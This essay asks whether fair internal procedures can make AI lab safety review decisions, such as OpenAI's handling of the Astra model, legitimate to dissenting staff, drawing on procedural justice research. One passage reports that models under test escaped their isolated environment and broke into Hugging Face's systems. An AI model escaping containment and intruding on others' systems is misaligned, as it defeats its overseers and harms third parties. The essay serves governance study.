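# Can procedural fairness make internal AI safety review decisions legitimate to dissenting staff?

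## Who decides that an AI model is safe enough, and what would make the decision legitimate?

Safety review is the internal process an AI company uses to judge whether it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each run this review under a safety framework, a published policy that specifies danger thresholds, the safeguards each threshold calls for, and who decides. California law now requires the largest developers to publish such a policy, but the company still makes the judgement about each model.

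Some of the company's own staff will think a given judgement is wrong. They may know the model better than the executive who approves it, and they then have to work under the decision or leave. A long line of psychology research suggests that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure was fair. This may or may not hold for a researcher who believes the decision could get people killed, and whether such a researcher *ought* to accept the decision is a separate question that may have a different answer.

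### From test results to approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while still developing it.

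Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur, what protections exist, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other terms.

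OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations. The final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can make decisions without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative scorecard from an advocacy organisation, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

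The Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee gained the authority to delay launches at that time. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it then and still does. The other members in 2024 were Quora head Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

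The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. Kolter also testified that he met no pushback. The group doubts that the committee can do much more than this, because the committee's members are part-time and the group found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it is supposed to supervise. Christiano's appointment slightly reduces this overlap, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

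Astra, a model that OpenAI tested in the summer of 2026, was the first to reach the top level of this scheme. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The framework calls for halting further development in that case until the company has specified safeguards to match. OpenAI had expected to specify them before any model reached that level, but had not. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra workloads had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Some Astra training that already met the new requirements continued.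 Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

Staff could disagree in good faith about whether OpenAI followed its own rule. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, without waiting for proof, and says it let only the workloads that met the new standard continue. But it wrote that standard after the model had arrived, and Not For Private Gain calls the safeguards improvised.

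The rule is now changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this. Until it finishes, the April 2025 text is the fullest public statement of who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European law, refers readers to that text on who decides. The status of the staff behind the reviews is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains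 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 text, gives the final decision to the chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two people deciding has safety as a formal duty. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal councils instead of a named officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive risk officer, and the median company got zero. The researchers could not tell from most of the policies who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores cover only written policies, some of which have since been revised, and a lab's practice may be better or worse than its policy.

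### What staff can disagree about

"I think this release is unsafe" can mean several things, and a review can answer some of them much better than others.

A dissenter's objection may be a claim about the facts. Between 7 August and 1 September, two competent people at OpenAI could have looked at the same Astra results and disagreed about whether the model had crossed the safety threshold. More testing narrows such disputes, though sometimes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was not monitoring those models because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as reported by Constantin, it had underestimated what they could do. Anyone who had argued beforehand for monitoring those tests would have been right in a factual disagreement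 with the company.

Two people can also agree on the facts and differ over how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but attaches no probability to the phrase. This is normal in the industry, where all twelve companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. The person who makes the decision therefore also decides what probability is acceptable, usually without stating it. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Some staff will find that realistic, while others will think a competitor's recklessness is no excuse, and test results can't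 settle that disagreement.

Which harms count is a similar question. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a retreat on mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it.

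Finally, a member of staff may think that the lab should not be building such a system at all, whatever the safeguards. Safety review can do almost nothing to address this objection, and a better Capabilities Report would not help. The SAG considers on what terms a model can go ahead, and even at the Critical threshold, development stops only until the company has worked out adequate protections.

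In practice, factual and moral disagreements overlap. Someone who already thinks the enterprise is reckless will tend to find an ambiguous test result alarming, while an executive with a launch date will tend to find it reassuring. Identifying the main disagreement still matters, because a company that answers a moral objection with more data will seem not to have listened.

### Two senses of legitimacy

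Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or an authority ought to be accepted. Normative legitimacy is whether it deserves acceptance, whatever anyone believes. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy takes an argument about who has the right to decide, on what grounds, and with what protection for those who bear the consequences.

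Suppose a lab calls a meeting before a risky cybersecurity test. Everyone who wants to speak does so, the executive in charge answers each point patiently, and the staff leave convinced that the decision to proceed should stand. Nobody in the room knows that the monitoring system does not cover this test. Perceived legitimacy is about as high as it can be, yet the decision rests on a false picture of the risk, and the outsiders whose computers the model might attack had no part in it. By contrast, a curt order to stop a training run may infuriate the people working on it and still deserve their compliance.

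A decision can be normatively legitimate without being correct. Citizens can have good reason to obey a law they think is mistaken, because a society would hardly function if people obeyed only the laws they agreed with. This reasoning depends on mistakes being tolerable and on having time to correct them, but some of the harms that safety frameworks describe would be intolerable and leave no time for correction.

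### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural fairness is fairness in how people reach a decision, as distinct from what they decide. The standard list of its components comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 proposed six rules people use to judge a procedure.

| Rule | What it asks for | An example in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same standard for everyone, and over time | A model with a launch deadline has to clear the same thresholds as one without |
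| Bias suppression | Deciders free of self-interest and fixed preconceptions | Reviewers' bonuses do not depend on the launch date |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | Testers measure a version of the model that does not refuse, so that refusals cannot hide what it can do |
| Correctability | A way to change a bad decision | The board can reverse a release |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of the groups affected | The engineers who would have to contain an escaped model help to set the terms of its testing |
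| Ethicality | Compatibility with basic moral standards | Nobody keeps an awkward result from the reviewers to win their approval |

On paper, OpenAI's procedure does fairly well on accuracy, and it has some correctability because the board can reverse decisions. It is weakest on bias suppression, because the executive responsible for the company's commercial success picks the advisers, may ignore their advice, and makes the final decision.

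Leventhal meant the rules to describe how people judge fairness, not to test whether a procedure deserves obedience. He thought that the weight people put on each rule would vary with the situation. But accurate information and disinterested reviewers also make a correct decision more likely, so a dissenter has reason to care about them whether or not the procedure feels fair. Consistency helps less, because a lab can consistently apply a bad threshold.

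Another central idea in fairness research is voice, the chance to tell the decision-maker one's view before the decision. It differs from decision control, which is power over the outcome. A researcher who presents a case to the SAG has voice, and a board committee that can stop a release has decision control. OpenAI's framework guarantees ordinary employees neither. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits on sensitive material, and they may report suspected violations or problems with how the company applies the policy. Managers may well consult them informally, but the framework does not entitle them to a hearing before the SAG makes its recommendation.

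### What a dissenter can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or try to change things ("voice"). Hirschman's use of "voice" is broader than the one in fairness research because it includes petitions, complaints to the board and appeals to the public, both before and after a decision. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving when leaving would be easy. Loyal members may object more strongly because they stayed, or they may keep quiet and hope that things improve.

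The option to resign (exit) can strengthen or weaken objections from inside an organisation (voice). A threat to resign gives an objection more force, particularly where skilled people are hard to replace. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the critics it most needs. At an AI lab, each contested release could therefore leave the remaining staff somewhat more comfortable with the next one.

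Hirschman also saw that leaving does not always free a person from harm. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but a parent who moves a child out of a failing public school still lives in a town with badly educated neighbours. A researcher who resigns over a catastrophic risk is like the parent, because they give up their say in the decision but remain exposed to its consequences.

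## Why do people accept decisions they dislike when the procedure is fair?

A researcher who stays at a lab and loses an argument may still accept the result if they think the procedure was fair. People who think a procedure was fair react better to an unwelcome decision than people who think it was unfair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Over about fifty years, researchers have found the effect among litigants, taxpayers, criminal defendants and employees. They agree much less about its cause, which matters to a lab because it determines when a hearing will no longer help staff accept a decision they dislike.

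### Speaking and deciding

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, started the field in the 1970s by studying how people want to settle disputes. They distinguished decision control from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Different procedures give disputants different amounts of each. Process control is close to what later researchers call voice.

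| Procedure | Who presents the case | Who decides | What it might look like in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The disputants | The disputants | A researcher and a product manager agree on the terms of a release |
| Mediation | The disputants, with a third party managing the discussion | The disputants | A colleague helps the two reach terms but cannot impose any |
| Adversarial | The disputants or their advocates | A third party | Each side argues its case to an executive |
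| Inquisitorial | A third party | The same third party | A reviewer collects the test results and rules on them alone |

Thibaut and Walker described several procedures to American students, leaving out words like "judge" and "lawyer", and asked which was fairest. MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), reports that a strong majority chose the adversarial one. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial. Most people seem willing to let someone else decide if they can argue their own case. But people with strong bargaining power often want to control the decision as well, and a researcher whom the lab would struggle to replace may have that power.

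People most liked the procedure that gave each side its own representative, but the decider then heard a more lopsided selection of the facts than when a neutral investigator assembled them. Thibaut and Walker later proposed using neutral investigation for disputes about the truth and adversarial argument for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, and disputes over AI models often mix questions of fact with differences over acceptable risk. A lab that designed its hearings only to satisfy staff could learn less about the model.

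### Being heard too late

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether giving people a voice would still help if it could not change the decision. They randomly assigned students to three groups for a task whose workload the experimenter set. The first group had no say. The second was told of a demanding but tentative workload, gave their views, and was then given a workload closer to what they wanted. The third was told that the workload was final, but the experimenter still invited their comments, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

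Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Students who spoke after it still rated it significantly fairer than those who had no say. They also felt more control over the workload, although the experimenter had told them the decision would not change. MacCoun quotes the researchers' conclusion that voice improves fairness judgements "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

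The students who spoke early also saw the experimenter move towards their view, so their higher ratings may reflect getting their way as well as being asked before the decision. The stakes were also only a workload in a laboratory task, far lower than those of a release that someone thinks could kill people. Still, the experiment shows that giving people a say can raise their ratings even when it doesn't influence the decision.

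The chance to speak may make a procedure seem fair even to people who don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students found the procedure, but speaking did not. A lab could therefore gain goodwill by holding an open meeting at which nobody objects, even though it would learn nothing about the model.

### Why a hearing helps

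Thibaut and Walker thought people value a hearing because it improves their chances of getting the outcome they want. The 1990 experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation, but it can still be part of it if people think about more than one decision. The same procedure is usually used again, so someone who loses today under a fair procedure can hope to do better later.

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) applies this reasoning to a study of 173 salaried employees at a manufacturing plant during a year-long pay freeze. Half of them attended workshops where they learned, among other things, that senior managers had tried to take employees' concerns into account and had applied the freeze impartially. Financial hardship from the freeze had no relation to these employees' trust in the company or commitment to it, although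 the relation was strong among those who did not attend.

This explanation predicts that a researcher who cannot see the board's reasoning will be more likely to accept its decision if earlier objections visibly delayed or changed releases. Without such a record, the researcher cannot tell whether the board weighed the objection and rejected it or never read it. The explanation also suggests that dissenters will be less likely to accept decisions about catastrophic risks, because the hope of winning next time is little comfort to someone who thinks this release could cause a disaster.

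Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, gave a different explanation in 1988. People's sense of who they are depends partly on the groups they belong to, and they judge how a group regards them by how its authorities treat them. They therefore look for signs that an authority is neutral, means well, and respects them. A hearing is a sign of respect even when it comes too late to affect the decision. This would explain the students' reactions, as well as the results of a survey MacCoun describes of people involved in injury lawsuits. Their satisfaction with the outcome depended more on whether they felt they had been treated with dignity than on how long the case took or what it cost them.

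If Lind and Tyler are right, a researcher may accept a decision whose reasoning stays secret if the board takes the researcher's objection seriously. Secrecy could still do harm if the researcher takes it to mean that the company doesn't trust its staff. The researcher also has to value the board's respect. In a survey of union members, those who found their supervisors' procedures fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions. The exceptions were members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. By analogy, courtesy from executives may do little for someone who is loyal to AI safety as a field and sees the company mainly as a place to work on it.

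Kees van den Bos and Lind argue that people use the fairness of a procedure as a substitute for knowing whether the deciders deserve trust. Anyone who lets others decide risks exploitation, and usually cannot check the deciders' motives. In experiments, voice made less difference to participants who already knew whether an authority was trustworthy than to those who had no information about this. It also made less difference when participants knew what other people had received, or learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. MacCoun noted in 2005 that most direct tests of this theory had taken place in laboratories, so it was unclear how often such conditions arise elsewhere.

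This theory closely describes a researcher who cannot see the board's reasoning. They will judge the board's deliberations by what they can observe, such as whether anyone asked for their view, had read their evidence or wrote back. These clues matter more when the lab reveals less. OpenAI's framework, for instance, does not promise to tell staff why leadership followed or rejected the advisory group's recommendation. The theory also predicts that a hearing will have little effect on staff who have already decided whether leadership is honest.

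The clues can mislead. *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005) reports an experiment in which the experimenter openly favoured another participant. This bias worsened people's reactions only if the experimenter had also denied them a chance to speak. Giving OpenAI's staff a good hearing might likewise make them less troubled by their chief executive's conflict of interest without reducing the conflict.

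All of these explanations could be partly right, and their importance may depend on whether researchers ask people before or after a decision. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people who had not yet received a decision preferred the procedure most likely to get them a good outcome. Once they knew the outcome, they judged the procedure by how well the authority had treated them. If lab staff are similar, they will ask for influence when the company designs its review process, but later judge the process by how well it treated them.

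### People who lose care more about procedure

Fair procedure has the largest effect on people who get a bad outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this pattern across 45 independent samples, in settings including layoffs, drug testing and court-ordered arbitration. People who got what they wanted reacted reasonably well however the decision was made, while those who didn't reacted much worse if they thought the procedure was unfair.

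Two of the studies they reviewed resemble safety review more than most. One surveyed 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. A good explanation did more to make the editor's decision seem fair when the journal had rejected the article than when it had invited a revision. The other followed 109 middle and senior managers in 20 teams working on a strategy. Each team's leader made a decision that either reflected the members' preferences or went against them. Some leaders showed that they had listened by taking notes and restating what members had said. This did more to strengthen the managers' commitment to the decision when it went against their preferences.

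The pattern is less certain than the 45 samples suggest. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured very different things. Their main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction between procedure and outcome on at least one important measure, and many of those studies tested several measures. One study tested 18 possible interactions among 79 employees whose supervisors had punished them, and found five. A footnote lists five studies that found no interaction and three that found one in the opposite direction. The pattern is probably real, since it appears in such varied settings, but nobody could use this review to estimate how much a fair hearing would soften a particular loss.

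The pattern also reverses for people's opinions of themselves. When students received exam results, the result affected their self-esteem *more* if they thought the marking was fair, plausibly because it is hard to blame a fair examiner. A researcher whose warning a careful panel rejects may likewise conclude that their own judgement was poor. That would produce acceptance, which would be welcome if the warning was mistaken but would teach one of the lab's better judges of risk to speak less confidently next time if it was correct.

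### How strong is the effect?

*Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 493 independent samples, the largest collection of workplace evidence. The table gives its correlations between employees' perceptions of procedural fairness and four other things. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The corrected figures allow for imprecise measurement.

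| Outcome | Correlation | Corrected correlation | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the organisation | .54 | .63 | 22 |
| Commitment to the organisation | .45 | .53 | 105 |
| Task performance | .19 | .24 | 57 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or sabotage | −.23 | −.28 | 30 |

Judging by the squared correlations, perceived fairness shares about 29 per cent of its variation with trust, but less than 4 per cent with performance. Colquitt and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses found correlations of .03 to .30 between various kinds of fairness and performance. Fairness is therefore more closely related to what employees think of their employer than to what they do. Even the figure for trust may be somewhat inflated, since employees who feel good about the company tend to rate both its fairness and its trustworthiness highly.

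None of the four outcomes is acceptance of a particular decision, and people can feel goodwill towards an institution without accepting everything it decides. Brockner and Wiesenfeld observe that fair procedure matters most for how people evaluate the institution, while satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the outcome seems fair. In pooled results from 183 earlier studies, satisfaction with an outcome likewise correlated more strongly with the fairness of the outcome (.52) than with the fairness of the procedure (.40). A researcher could praise the lab's review process and still think that its latest release was a mistake.

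Some of the best evidence on acceptance comes from American federal courts that sent civil cases to arbitration. Either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial, so accepting it was a choice with money at stake. In data from courts in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept were more strongly related to how fair they found the hearing (a standardised coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20).

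Accepting a decision and complying with it can have different causes. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Whether people said they accepted the outcome depended heavily on how far they trusted the authorities (.46) and how fairly they felt treated (.32), and very little on whether the outcome was fair (.09). The same factors barely predicted whether people complied (.12, .06 and .07). The researchers suggest that people may also comply because they fear force or punishment. Lab employees have salaries and shares to lose, so an executive who sees them keep working after a disputed release learns little about whether they accept it.

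Most of these figures come from surveys, which don't settle what causes what. Tyler argues that fair procedures make an authority seem legitimate, and that people then accept its policies. The political scientist James Gibson argued the reverse, that people who already regard an institution as legitimate are inclined to find its procedures fair. In national survey data from 1987, Gibson found correlations of .42 between fairness and legitimacy and .15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only .05 between fairness and acceptance, which was not statistically significant. Tyler and a colleague replied that this is what Tyler's theory predicts. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the first two correlations should be multiplied, and .42 × .15 is about .06, close to the .05 Gibson found. Even if this reply is right, an effect of .06 is tiny. MacCoun sides mostly with Tyler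 but thinks that causation almost certainly runs in both directions. A lab therefore can't treat a favourable staff survey as proof that its procedure caused the favourable views.

Experiments avoid this problem, and recent ones still find the effect. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) gave participants either a fair or an unfair legal procedure. Those who had the fair one trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The increase in trust was clear among participants who did not attribute their result to outside causes, but smaller and not statistically significant among those who did. Van den Bos also helped develop the theory that fairness substitutes for trust, so this is not a replication by sceptics. If this limit also holds outside the courtroom, it matters for labs, because a dissenter who thinks a rival's launch date decided the question is attributing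 the decision to an outside cause.

### When people notice that nobody listened

Voice can also make things worse. Robert Folger, a psychologist who ran some of the early experiments on voice, is associated with the frustration effect, in which people who had a say and lost resent the result more than people who had no say. Other people's opinions can contribute to this resentment. Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that people's views of a decision's fairness shifted with what others said about it afterwards. A researcher at a lab who was half satisfied with a hearing may think less of it after talking to colleagues who consider it a charade.

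Folger's later theory helps explain the resentment. People feel most wronged when they can easily imagine a better outcome and nobody has justified the one they got. A hearing invites a dissenter to describe the better outcome in detail, perhaps a month's delay and two more tests. If the lab then goes ahead without replying, the dissenter has a vivid alternative in mind and no reason why it was rejected. An explanation would address this directly, but only if the dissenter found it adequate.

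Some managers ask for views they have already decided to ignore, which researchers call pseudo voice. At a Dutch healthcare institution, 137 employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded what they said, and how often they spoke up. Employees who saw more opportunity reported speaking up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict within their teams. The survey took place at one time in one organisation, so it cannot show that sham consultation caused employees to speak up less. Managers might instead stop listening to teams that rarely say anything useful.

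The institution's managers answered the same questions, and on a seven-point scale they admitted to slightly more disregard (2.50) than their employees perceived (2.08). Only 14 managers replied and the difference is small, but it suggests that employees can overestimate how much attention their views receive. A sham consultation that nobody detects should produce as much goodwill as a real one. A sham is harder to sustain in a lab, because the lab makes release decisions repeatedly and its researchers are practised at noticing when an input has no effect on an output.

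Promising people control over a decision and then overriding them may be riskier than promising only to hear them. In an experiment on performance targets, people who could comment on their target were more satisfied, even when it was very hard to reach. Voting on the target did not increase satisfaction, and people given a higher target than they had voted for saw the vote as fake participation. A lab that polls its safety staff on a release and then overrules them could harm itself more than one that tells them at the outset that their views are advisory.

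### Can fair treatment pacify people who are right?

The late-voice experiment troubled the researchers who ran it. If people feel more in control even after an experimenter has told them that nothing will change, an authority that hides this should find it easier still to satisfy them. MacCoun develops this worry at length. Respect and attention take little effort to give, and authorities can offer them in place of a better decision. Critics call the result "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how an arrangement works against them.

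In an injury case MacCoun describes, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client wanted a day in court. The judge put on a robe, led the client into an empty courtroom and invited her to sit in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. Employers have a similar incentive. In a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, whether they sued was more strongly related to how the employer treated them at termination than to how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment could have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

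One can defend the judge. The plaintiff wanted to tell her story to someone in authority, she did so, and the settlement may have been a good one. If it was a bad one, she was the person harmed. But if a lab's hearing persuades a researcher to drop a correct warning about a dangerous model, most of the people harmed will be outsiders who never had a hearing.

One reply to the worry, from Tyler, is that the psychology describes when people defer to authorities, not whether they should. This is a fair defence of research on perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular hearing deserves their trust.

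Another reply is that the evidence does not fit mass pacification very well. Many of the clearest effects come from civil disputes between ordinary people, where the court has no obvious interest in who wins. The union survey also found that people who felt detached from the wider society responded *less* to fair procedure, so those with the most reason for suspicion were not the easiest to win over. At a lab, hearings would therefore work best on loyal employees and worst on committed critics. That is some reassurance that hearings would not pacify the critics, but loyal employees can also be right about a danger, and the company is more likely to believe them.

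Being content with a fair hearing can also be reasonable once a matter is closed, since psychologists generally regard adjusting to what one cannot change as healthy. But before a release, the lab can still reverse its decision, and a researcher who has accepted it has stopped trying to persuade the lab to do so.

MacCoun proposes testing the worry empirically by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. A lab could do this fairly easily by asking staff how often they think an objection has changed the terms of a release, then checking their answers against its records. If staff guessed one in three and the actual rate was one in fifty, much of their acceptance would rest on a mistake, even if the executives had listened sincerely.

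## Does a fair procedure still work on people who think the decision is morally wrong?

Much of the evidence for the fair process effect comes from people who had lost money, a lawsuit or an easier workload. A researcher who thinks a release could kill people has a different kind of complaint, and may find a courteous hearing irrelevant. Political scientists have measured how much procedure matters compared with the outcome, and psychologists have studied people who see the outcome as a moral issue. Both groups found that fair procedure increases acceptance less than the older research suggests, though they have not shown that it has no effect.

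### Procedure against outcome in 27 experiments

Most surveys on fairness relate people's acceptance of a decision to how fair they felt the procedure was. But an authority can choose only the procedure, not how fair people think it is. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) therefore ran 27 experiments in Sweden to trace how the actual procedure affects people's opinion of it and, through that opinion, their acceptance of the decision.

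In 18 of the experiments, participants read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and stated which outcome they preferred. They then read what the decision was and whether experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum had made it. The researchers varied both at random. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the decision-making was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the result.

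The other nine experiments used real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, which the class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a party. They again asked for preferences beforehand and randomly assigned the decision procedure. In one experiment, some classes had a fair vote, while in others the experimenter sided with the losing option and made the pupils vote again.

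Getting the preferred outcome consistently raised acceptance about twice as much as getting the better procedure. This ratio overstates how much procedure would help a lab, because in 15 of the experiments the better procedure was a direct vote by the people affected. Such a vote is decision control, which a lab is unlikely to give its staff over a release. The choice between experts and politicians as decision-makers is closer to the one a lab faces, and it rarely affected acceptance.

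| Link in the chain | Experiments in which it was statistically significant |
|---|---|
| The actual procedure affected how fair people thought it was | 19 of 27 |
| Getting the preferred outcome affected how fair people thought the procedure was | 25 of 27 |
| People who thought the procedure fairer accepted the decision more | 27 of 27 |
| Getting the preferred outcome directly affected acceptance | 26 of 27 |

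The familiar finding in the third row held every time. But improving the procedure may still do little for acceptance, because it has to raise perceived fairness, which in turn has to raise acceptance, and the two effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.2 points and each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. Acceptance then rises by only 0.1. A lab that surveys its staff and finds that those who trust safety review also accept its decisions has measured the second effect, but it still doesn't know how much a better review would raise acceptance.

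Most of the participants were aged 16 to 19, but adults recruited at Gothenburg's railway station and at a training day for school staff reacted in much the same way. Esaiasson and colleagues also ran an experiment about a local ban on begging, a heated national issue at the time, with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited panel. The outcome had a large effect on acceptance, but whether a referendum or the local council had decided made no significant difference.

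These policies applied to everyone, whereas most research on procedural fairness concerns how authorities treat individuals, such as when police stop a driver. A decision to release a model is more like a policy. The researchers acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions even when they don't win acceptance of a particular one, and that a single experiment could not detect this effect. A lab makes release decisions often enough for this effect to matter.

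Consultation also has to be believable. In a survey experiment and a case study by Esaiasson and colleagues, citizens accepted decisions more readily when politicians listened and explained themselves than when they followed majority opinion. This worked only if citizens were convinced that the politicians had listened, and those who disliked the decision found that hard to believe. Dissenting researchers may therefore doubt that an executive considered their objections, even if the executive read them in full.

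### When people are sure they know the right answer

The Swedish experiments cannot show whether moral objections differ from other objections, because a preferred outcome can be anything from a class party to a law that someone supports on principle. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, thinks they do. She argues that people with a strong moral conviction, meaning an attitude they hold as a matter of right and wrong, judge an authority by whether it reaches the right result.

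Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016) explain in *Morality and Justice* that people who don't know the right decision rely on signs that the authority is trustworthy, such as whether it let everyone speak. People who are certain of the right answer can check whether the authority reached it, and will take a wrong answer as a sign that the system is broken. Children make a similar distinction. They think hitting is wrong even if a teacher says it is fine, but they will follow a seating plan only if it comes from someone entitled to set one.

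Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested the idea on students reading about a murder trial. When first asked what justice requires, 61 students agreed strongly that courts must convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, with averages above 7 on a nine-point scale. They were neutral, averaging 5.08, about letting some guilty people go free because nobody could prove their guilt.

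Another 136 students read a newspaper account in which a detective, acting on an informer's tip, asked for a warrant to search a murder suspect's home. In one version, the detective admitted that the informer was untested, and the trial judge later excluded the evidence from the search. In the other, the detective lied about the informer's record, and the jury heard the evidence. Some students also read that the defendant, or another man, had bragged about the murders, which the police did not know. The rest read only that people close to the investigation disagreed about the defendant's guilt. The account ended with the defendant either convicted or acquitted.

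The researchers measured nothing before the verdict, since the article supplied the students' beliefs about guilt. Afterwards they asked the students how fair the outcome and the process had been, but not whether they accepted the verdict. Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41 per cent of the variation in how fair students found the outcome, and the detective's conduct explained 3 per cent. Conduct mattered only when guilt was unclear, and its effect in that case, 8 per cent of the variation, narrowly missed statistical significance.

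Skitka and Houston then tested reactions to a far worse procedure in a study of 123 students. Some read that the court had convicted and executed the defendant. Others read that a victim's father had shot him outside the courthouse before the trial began. When the students knew he was guilty, they did not rate the shooting as a significantly less fair outcome than the execution. When they knew he was innocent, they thought both outcomes were unfair. The trial made the outcome seem fairer only when his guilt was unclear, with an average rating of 0.35 for the execution and −1.29 for the shooting on a scale from −4 to 4.

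"No consequence" is too strong a conclusion from these experiments. The first had only about 11 students reading each of its 12 versions of the article, too few to rule out a modest effect of procedure. The students also noticed when the detective lied. His conduct explained 17 per cent of the variation in how fair they found the investigation and trial, slightly more than the 14 per cent explained by whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt. The published averages for this measure are inconsistent with one another, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Students could apparently recognise a proper investigation and still think the verdict was unjust. A researcher at a lab might likewise consider a safety review careful but its conclusion indefensible.

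### Opinions before and after a real decision

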